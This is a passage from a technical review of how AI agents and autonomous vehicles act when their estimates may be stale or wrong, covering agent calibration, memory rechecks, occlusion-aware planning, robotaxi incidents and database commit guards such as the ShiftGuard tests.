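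Reading the finished code did not improve the estimates, perhaps because plausible code is reassuring. Estimates made partway through were no better. They fell in 97% of Claude's runs, but by about as much in successes as in failures. Asking the models to look for bugs made all three less overconfident. GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad code, though, so they distinguished the two no better than before. Claude's and Gemini's fell more for bad code, but with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance.

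Some self-checks find real errors. In one task, the agent had to make a library website return an extra identifier. An ordinary review of the code put the chance that it was right at 85%. A review that looked for bugs found that another function would still leave the identifier out, and put the chance at 25%. The code was wrong, and the evidence was in files available to both reviews.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that GPT-5.1 agents were overconfident on all five of its benchmarks. These models are about a year old, and agents may be able to learn more accurate confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents on whether each whole task had succeeded, and reported that this made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of the outcome.

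### Changes the agent has not observed

Better self-assessment can't help an agent detect a change that left no trace in its context. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that the stated confidence of small and mid-sized models was close to chance at indicating whether the state had changed since they read it. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) proposes that the software around the model should update old tool results when their source changes, but this works only if something reports the change.

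In *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) studied changes that happen without any notification. In their example, an agent looks up a friend by phone number, sends a payment and stores the friend's payment address. Someone else later gets the number. When asked to pay that number again, the agent uses the stored address and pays the friend instead of the number's new owner. Their benchmark, StaleWorld, makes changes like this between sessions in a set of simulated apps, and runs the same tasks without the changes for comparison.

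On 700 of the tasks, an agent that reused its notes succeeded 83% of the time when nothing had changed and 18% when something had. An agent without memory succeeded 69% of the time after the same changes. In all 1,260 cases where the first agent had earlier found an answer that was now outdated, it gave that answer again. In 849 runs that involved actions such as payments and messages, it acted on the wrong target 143 times. The notes accurately recorded what the agent had once read, so rereading them could not have exposed the error.

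Every method in this section has the limit that Zhao and colleagues proved for agents shown only the first of two matching records. If a belief is right in one possible state of the world and wrong in another, and both states produce the same observations, a monitor must raise the alarm equally often in both:

P(alarm | belief wrong) = P(alarm | belief right)

Some errors produce the same observations as a correct estimate would, so a detector that relies on those observations and has a 1% false-alarm rate catches only 1% of these errors, however sophisticated it is. Examples include drift that a tracker mistakes for motion, counterfeit satellite signals, and a reassigned phone number.

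### When to look again

Only a new observation can expose such an error, and only if its result would differ between the two states. If a scanner is drifting, another scan from it adds nothing, but a radar reading might show which state is correct. Ren and Zhang propose storing each note with the facts it depends on, such as who has the phone number, and a query that rereads those facts. Ordinary code runs the query before the agent reuses the note.

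These checks rejected all 537 notes that the changes had made invalid, and raised no false alarms in 3,271 cases where only unrelated data had changed. The agent succeeded in 71% of tasks after a change, slightly more often than the agent without memory, and each success cost 26% less. The checks' scores were perfect partly because the researchers wrote them for known types of task. On 87 other tasks, a version in which the model wrote its own checks succeeded 56% of the time after a change, about as often as the agent without memory.

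A check also detects changes only in the records it reads. If the check on a note about a user's most-played song reads only the top three songs, it will miss a lower-ranked song that overtakes all three. Reading every song would catch this, but it may take as much work as answering the question again. Ren and Zhang find that when an answer depends on that many records, the agent may as well start over.

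They treat the choice as a comparison of expected costs. If p is the probability that the fact has changed, and reusing a note costs almost nothing, the options are:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Trust the note | p × loss from a wrong action |
| Check it first | cost of checking + p × cost of starting again |
| Start again | cost of starting again |

An agent can rely on an older record to answer a question than to send money, because a wrong payment usually does more damage. Suppose the loss is 1 unit for a check, 10 for starting again and 100 for a wrong action. Checking then has the lowest expected loss when p, the probability that the estimate is wrong, is between about 1% and 90%. If facts of this kind change at random, once in 100 days on average, p passes the lower limit 27 hours after the last observation. If a wrong action loses 10,000 units, as an irreversible payment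 might, the lower limit falls to about 0.01%, and p passes it after 14 minutes.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* reaches a similar conclusion without calculations. It argues that monitoring should be most robust where the stakes are high and the action is hard to undo, and warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people who have to respond to it.

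This calculation depends on how old the reading is and how often such facts change, not on the agent's own confidence. The agent can learn the rate of change only from past checks. If it never rechecks a type of record, it can't find out that those records need rechecking, which is a reason to recheck a few even when they seem safe.

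## Acting safely when the estimate may be wrong

An agent often has to act before it can make another observation to confirm the true state. It can then choose an action that is acceptable in every state that might be true, instead of the best action for its best guess. A car that can't see behind a parked van can slow down, and a software agent that isn't sure a record is unchanged can make its command conditional on the record's contents.

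### Planning for more than one possible state

One method is to limit the probability of a collision. *Gaussian Belief Trees for Chance Constrained Asymptotically Optimal Motion Planning* (2022) represents a robot's position as a normal distribution and looks for the best plan that keeps the collision probability below a limit at every step. Suppose a warehouse robot's sideways error has a standard deviation of 0.3 m and the limit is one in 1,000. The robot must stay at least 3.09 standard deviations, or 0.93 m, from the shelf beside it. If the standard deviation grows to 0.5 m, the margin grows to 1.5 m, and a longer route where the robot can see landmarks may be better. Because the limit applies to each step, a 50-step plan could have a total collision risk of almost 5%.

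The limit holds only if the distribution is accurate. *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016) points out that many planners assume a normal distribution to save computing time, and in general lose their guarantee because they don't track the true belief. Suppose the robot mistakes one aisle marker for another 1% of the time and is then 2 m closer to the shelf than it thinks. A normal distribution with the correct overall variance widens the margin only to about 1.1 m, so the robot would still hit the shelf about 1% of the time, ten times the limit.

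The other main method, which doesn't use probabilities, is to accept a plan only if it is safe in every state that fits the observations and some physical limits, such as a top speed. For example, if a pedestrian hidden from a self-driving car can move at up to 2.8 m/s, the area where they might be grows by 2.8 m in every direction each second. It shrinks when the car's sensors show that parts of the road are empty.

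Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, combine this method with ordinary prediction. Every 0.2 seconds, their planner generates possible speed plans for the next 5 seconds. Each plan must avoid the road users the car can see, assuming they move as predicted, and must leave the car able to brake to a stop without hitting anything that could be hidden. If no plan passes both tests, the car carries out the emergency stop it verified in the previous cycle, so a safe stop is always available as long as the assumptions about hidden traffic are right.

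### How fast to approach a hidden crossing

A car can stop for something hidden only if its stopping distance is no longer than the distance it can see. The warehouse robot formula in the section on unsafe actions, without the extra margin, gives that stopping distance.

Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill, where its view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m. With a delay of 0.2 s and a braking rate of 5 m/s², the highest safe speed at the crest is 11.3 m/s. At its target speed of 15 m/s, the car would need 25.5 m to stop and would hit a stationary vehicle at about 10 m/s.

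In a comparison of three planners for a car approaching a crest, the first ignored hidden areas, kept close to its target speed and could not stop in time. The second also ignored hidden areas, but a separate safety filter intervened when a hidden vehicle could have been too close. With this planner, the car braked hard at the crest even when the road was empty, then accelerated rapidly until the filter restricted it again. The third planner allowed for hidden vehicles from the start, so the car slowed down early and the filter never had to intervene.

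The simulation had one lane and assumed that the car correctly detected everything in view, so the guarantee doesn't cover missed detections. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating the edges of the visible area as hidden to allow for some perception errors. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns the possible movements of hidden vehicles into speed limits, and reports better safety and shorter travel times at intersections, in simulation and with real vehicles.

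Pedestrians are harder to plan for because they can step out much closer to the car. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a rule-based driver for such scenes. The driver reacts 0.5 s after a pedestrian becomes visible and brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The table uses those values in the same formula and adds a wet road, where the car can brake only half as hard.

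| Distance at which the pedestrian appears | Highest safe speed, dry road | Highest safe speed, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 4.0 m/s (14 km/h) | 3.3 m/s (12 km/h) |
| 10 m | 9.3 m/s (33 km/h) | 7.2 m/s (26 km/h) |
| 20 m | 14.3 m/s (52 km/h) | 10.8 m/s (39 km/h) |

A car would have to pass every parked van at 14 km/h or less to be able to stop for anyone who might step out 3 m ahead. No robotaxi company could run a service that way, so developers must decide which hidden people the car should be designed to allow for. Nyberg and colleagues limit their guarantee to road users who obey traffic rules, which usually excludes a child running between parked cars.

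Caution also delays the car when nobody is there. The rule-based driver's scenes come in pairs, one with a pedestrian and one without. It slows down in both because it can't distinguish them until the pedestrian appears. Suppose a car slows from 13 m/s to 9.3 m/s for each gap between parked vans, brakes and accelerates at 1.5 m/s², and holds the lower speed for 20 m. It loses 1.3 seconds per gap. If someone steps out of one gap in 100,000, the car loses about 37 hours for each pedestrian who appears.

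Small differences in speed matter a great deal in these crashes. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old who had got out of a car queued near a school and quickly crossed in front of it. She had minor injuries. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond a stretch with a 15 mph limit. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo says the robotaxi hit her at under 6 mph and estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph.

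With constant braking, a car can stop from 15.9 mph in the distance it needs to slow from 17 to 6 mph. If the robotaxi had kept to the 15 mph limit it had just left, it might have stopped in time. This is a rough estimate, since a slower car would have arrived later, when the child was further across. Waymo's comparison with a human driver appears to take the approach speed as given, so it measures how quickly the car reacted, not whether it should have slowed down for a queue of cars outside a school. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

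### When stopping is the wrong fallback

When an agent stops trusting its estimate, it needs a fallback, an action that is acceptable without that estimate. A car's usual fallback is to stop, but this is safe only if the car is right about where it is stopping. Moving can also be unsafe, as when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it when it should have stayed where it was.

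On January 7, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix reportedly drove onto light-rail tracks and stopped as a train approached, and its passenger got out. The car then continued along the tracks near another train, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1541*. On November 17, another Waymo car got stuck on trolley tracks in San Diego with the crossing gates down. It reversed through the gate arm to get clear, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. Neither report mentions a collision with a train or explains why the cars stopped. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local transport officials called for more local control over driverless vehicles after the San Diego incident and California's freeway ban.

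Driving through a crossing barrier is normally wrong, but it is better than waiting on the tracks for a train. A self-driving car can't reliably make that choice unless it has detected that it is on a railway. If its estimate is uncertain, it should avoid entering any place where it could not safely stop, and check that there is room on the far side before it crosses.

A stop that is safe for one car can also endanger other people when many cars stop at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that these requests far exceeded their usual volume from about 5 pm, and that some cars stood at intersections while they waited.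 Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm.

Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without help. Waymo notes that some had other causes, such as congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure probably counts stops, not cars. It also reports that Waymo had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases, and that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes.

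The power cut created the same uncertainty for every car in the area at once. Suppose 70 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 140 a minute. If 150 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after an hour a new request waits more than four minutes. An event that affects a whole city can therefore overwhelm a staff large enough for unrelated requests, even if it increases demand only modestly.

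Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to tell its cars that a district has no power. Telling a car about an outage raises its prior probability that a signal is dark, so it needs less camera evidence before it can proceed without asking. In July 2026, NHTSA called on developers to address a wider problem, a clear pattern of driverless cars entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters.

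### Remote assistance and its delay

A remote worker usually advises a robotaxi but doesn't steer it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its centres in the US and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. It reports around 70 workers on duty for 3,000 vehicles. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives figures from other companies. Their average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility gave a worst case of 500. Several companies said their cars are designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, if the link fails or becomes too slow.

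The worker's response time usually adds more delay. If a worker takes 5 seconds to study the scene, the answer reaches the car 5.3 seconds after the cameras recorded the images, or 5.5 seconds if the centre is abroad. This delay is acceptable for a car waiting at a junction if the car checks the scene again before moving. Remote advice would arrive too late to prevent a crash that is two seconds away.

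Remote advice can also be wrong when it arrives on time. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that, on January 12, 2026, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing. The car then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The worker was in Michigan, so the longer delay from overseas centres was not the cause. The car was right to stop, and asking for help led it to make the error.

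All seven companies that Markey's office questioned said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case shows why this is hard to guarantee, since a car usually asks only when it is unsure. The car should combine the worker's answer with the evidence from its own cameras instead of treating the answer as final. Suppose it is 70% sure that the signals are active, and workers answer correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability falls to 11%, which is about 100 times the braking threshold of one in a thousand from the section on unsafe actions. Three independent "No" answers would be needed to bring it below the threshold.

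### Restricting actions without correcting the estimate

A company can also reduce the harm from wrong estimates by forbidding some of the actions that depend on them. Waymo did this when it made its cars prioritize waiting for a school bus over clearing the way. California's regulator went further in November 2026 and banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

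The clearest example is the August 2026 recall of 223 vehicles by Avride, which tests automated cars with an operator on board. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride says that its software could make a car veer or merge into the next lane without yielding to a vehicle there or keeping a safe distance from it. The operator could have too little warning to intervene. Avride attributes the problem to conditions in which the software "may execute inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence".

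Given the "high confidence", a rule that stops the car when confidence is low would not have helped. Avride instead restricted sideways manoeuvres, limited which lanes the car may enter, and blocked lane changes when the software identifies a possible conflict. A later update warns the operator of a possible collision. It is unclear from the filing whether the software had estimated the other vehicles' positions wrongly or had planned badly from correct estimates, and the filing contains no claim that the new software estimates positions better.

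A ban on entering certain lanes works even if the car misjudges the traffic in them, but a rule that blocks lane changes when the software identifies a conflict fails if the car hasn't detected the other vehicle. Avride released the restrictions between January and March 2026 and had them on all its cars by April 27. NHTSA's investigation cites 21 incidents from December to April, which overlaps with the rollout, so the filing doesn't show how well the restrictions work.

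### Matching software safeguards to errors

Software agents have more ways to limit damage than cars do, because a program can often reject, repeat or undo a command. Each of these safeguards catches a different kind of error.

| Safeguard | Error it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read again just before writing | A fact that has changed since the agent read it | A change between the new read and the write |
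| Read back afterwards | A command that failed or only partly worked | Damage that nobody can undo |
| Stable identifiers that are never reissued | A name or number that now refers to something else | An agent that picked the wrong record at the start |
| Repeat-safe requests | A success that looked like a failure, as after a timeout | A first request that was already wrong |
| Narrow permissions | An action on something outside the task | A mix-up between two things the agent may change |
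| Reversible operations | Any error that someone notices in time | Messages people have read and money they have withdrawn |
| Human confirmation | An error that a person can see in the request | Anything the request leaves out |

A repeat-safe request carries a unique code, called an idempotency key. If a payment system receives the same code twice, it pays once and sends the first result again. In the earlier example, five refund requests timed out, although three of them had gone through. If each request had carried a code, the agent could resend all five, and the system would pay only the two missing refunds. The code must stay the same when the agent retries, so the software around the model should generate it.

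The code doesn't prevent duplicates if someone else has already done the job. If a colleague refunded the customer by hand, the payment system will treat the agent's request as new and pay again unless it checks whether the order has already been refunded. Reading back can also mislead the agent, because many databases return data from copies that lag behind the original. An agent that reads too soon may see the old value and conclude that a successful command failed.

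For tasks with several steps, engineers can pair each step with one that compensates for it, an arrangement called a saga. If an agent books a hotel and then finds no flight, the software cancels the hotel booking. Delayed deletion similarly lets engineers reverse a mistake. The 48-hour delay that Railway later added to its interface would have given PocketOS time to recover its database.

Human confirmation works best when the request includes the facts that could reveal a mistake. The prompt "Delete this volume, which production is using?" would probably have stopped the PocketOS deletion, while "Delete this volume?" gives the user little to judge by. Waiting for a person also lengthens the check-to-use gap. If a manager approves a payment an hour after the agent requested it, the software should check again that the invoice is still unpaid.

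### The ShiftGuard tests of commit guards

Even if an agent rereads the state just before writing, the state can change between the read and the write. A commit guard avoids this problem by making the check part of the write, so that the database makes the change only if a condition holds at that moment. The designer still has to decide what the guard should check. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, by Zheng and colleagues, compares the options using ShiftGuard, a test of 16 operations such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access.

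One operation promotes a data snapshot, making a stored copy the official one. The agent reads that the snapshot has passed validation and is at version 17. Before the agent's command takes effect, another program changes something. The global guard blocks the command if anything in the system has changed, the version guard blocks it if the snapshot's version has changed, and the condition guard checks whether promotion is still allowed.

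| Change before the command takes effect | Global guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit counter changes, version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere, version stays 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Only the first change makes promotion unsafe. Zheng and colleagues ran such races on the PostgreSQL database. Wherever there was a gap between the check and the write, they made the change happen in that gap. The main test used correct commands written by the researchers, with 3,520 decisions for each method.

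| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Tasks safely completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock the record, check, then write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

Checking before writing was no better than not checking, because every change arrived after the check. The last column also counts tasks that ended correctly because the other program had done the work, so a guard that blocks the agent can still score above zero. Locking the record did best because the other program had to wait. But an agent can't reasonably hold a lock for the several seconds a language model takes to respond, so locking is practical only for the final check and write.

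These percentages reflect the design of the races. Changes that made the action unsafe occurred in five of the 11 conditions, which gives the 45.5%, and four of the five harmless changes altered the version number, which gives the 80%. In a second test, other programs made changes at random times. With 16 of these programs running and few harmless changes, writing without a check was unsafe in 66.0% of attempts, while checking just before the write was unsafe in at most 0.2% across the whole test. Checking just before the write therefore removes most of the risk in ordinary use, but not when an attacker can time the change.

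In the same test, agents safely completed fewer attempts with stricter guards when the system was busy. When 70% of the changes were harmless, they safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the condition guard, 33.5% with the version guard and 3.5% with the global guard. Each guard typically took less than a millisecond, so speed is not a reason to avoid them.

### What the language models added

Zheng and colleagues also replayed 3,456 commands proposed by three small models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B. Each command included the version number the model expected. When the guard relied on that number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. When the surrounding software supplied the version number it had recorded during the read, none did.

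Suppose the agent reads version 17 but writes 18 in its command. If another program then makes a harmful change that raises the version to 18, the numbers match and the guard lets the command through. Phi-4-mini miscopied the version number in 43.7% of its commands, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. The models that copied the number faithfully had unsafe-write rates of 1.1% or less.

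The models described in the previous section, whose confidence was uninformative, put 87% of their commands in the highest confidence band. Their AUC for separating safe from unsafe commands was between 0.41 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, scored 0.53 and 0.49. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026. A leading model would probably copy version numbers without error, but its confidence still couldn't reflect a change it hasn't read about.

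The information in the refusal affected what the models did next. When they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the record, they tried the unsafe command again after 48.2% of blocks. Showing them the current record reduced this to 26.6%. Also telling them that a required condition had failed reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the condition reduced it to 1.6%. The guard would have stopped these attempts too, but an agent that understands the refusal wastes less time and can look for another way to do the task.

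### Strict freshness or stated conditions

The condition guard scored perfectly partly because every harmful change in the main test broke a condition that the guard checked. Zheng and colleagues therefore added five hazards that the written conditions did not mention, and the guard missed all of them in every trial.

In three of the five cases, an approval had expired, a newer snapshot had already become the official one, or another program had started replacing the same password. Each of these events changed the record's version, so the version and global guards blocked the command. In the other two, a new program had begun to use a file that the agent was about to delete, or the system had run out of spare capacity. Those facts were in other tables, and all three guards let the command through. Even the "global" guard covered only changes that its designers had connected to it. Outside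 the test, a version guard might also miss an approval that reaches its expiry date, because an approval can expire without anyone editing the record.

Writing down the missing condition isn't always enough. Zheng and colleagues added a rule that the agent may delete a file only if nothing uses it. The rule blocked the deletion when the other program had already registered its use of the file. When the deletion and the registration overlapped, the database checked the rule against an older view of the data and deleted the file in all 100 trials. The rule worked for overlapping operations only once both programs had to lock the file's record first, which added about 0.2 milliseconds.

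A guard can also allow unsafe writes when it leaves out a condition its designers knew about. When the guard didn't check whether company policy still allowed the action, 8.0% of the models' decisions led to unsafe writes. The result was the same when the software checked permission in a separate system before the write, because someone could withdraw the permission between the check and the write.

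A version guard blocks some safe writes, and a condition guard can miss problems that nobody wrote a condition for, so the choice between them depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose a record has changed but still meets every written condition. If an unsafe write would be 1,000 times as harmful as redoing the work, the agent should stop when the chance of an unwritten problem is above one in a thousand. The chance is probably above that when the agent is deleting a customer's data, and few other programs should be changing the record at that moment, so a version guard would rarely block the agent unnecessarily. When the agent is restarting a failed job on a busy server, an unsafe write may be only 10 times as harmful as redoing the work, and a version guard could block the agent repeatedly over changes to an audit counter.

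A designer can also combine version checks with written conditions. The command goes ahead if the version hasn't changed. Otherwise, the software checks the written conditions and, for serious actions, also shows the model or a person exactly what changed. DynWeb's validator similarly checks whether a change to a web page affects the intended click. Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier system, ATR, that selectively rechecks actions after a version change to preserve the safe ones. Combining the checks reduces needless refusals without relying on a complete list of dangers written in advance, but it still can't catch a change that leaves the record's version the same and breaks no written condition.
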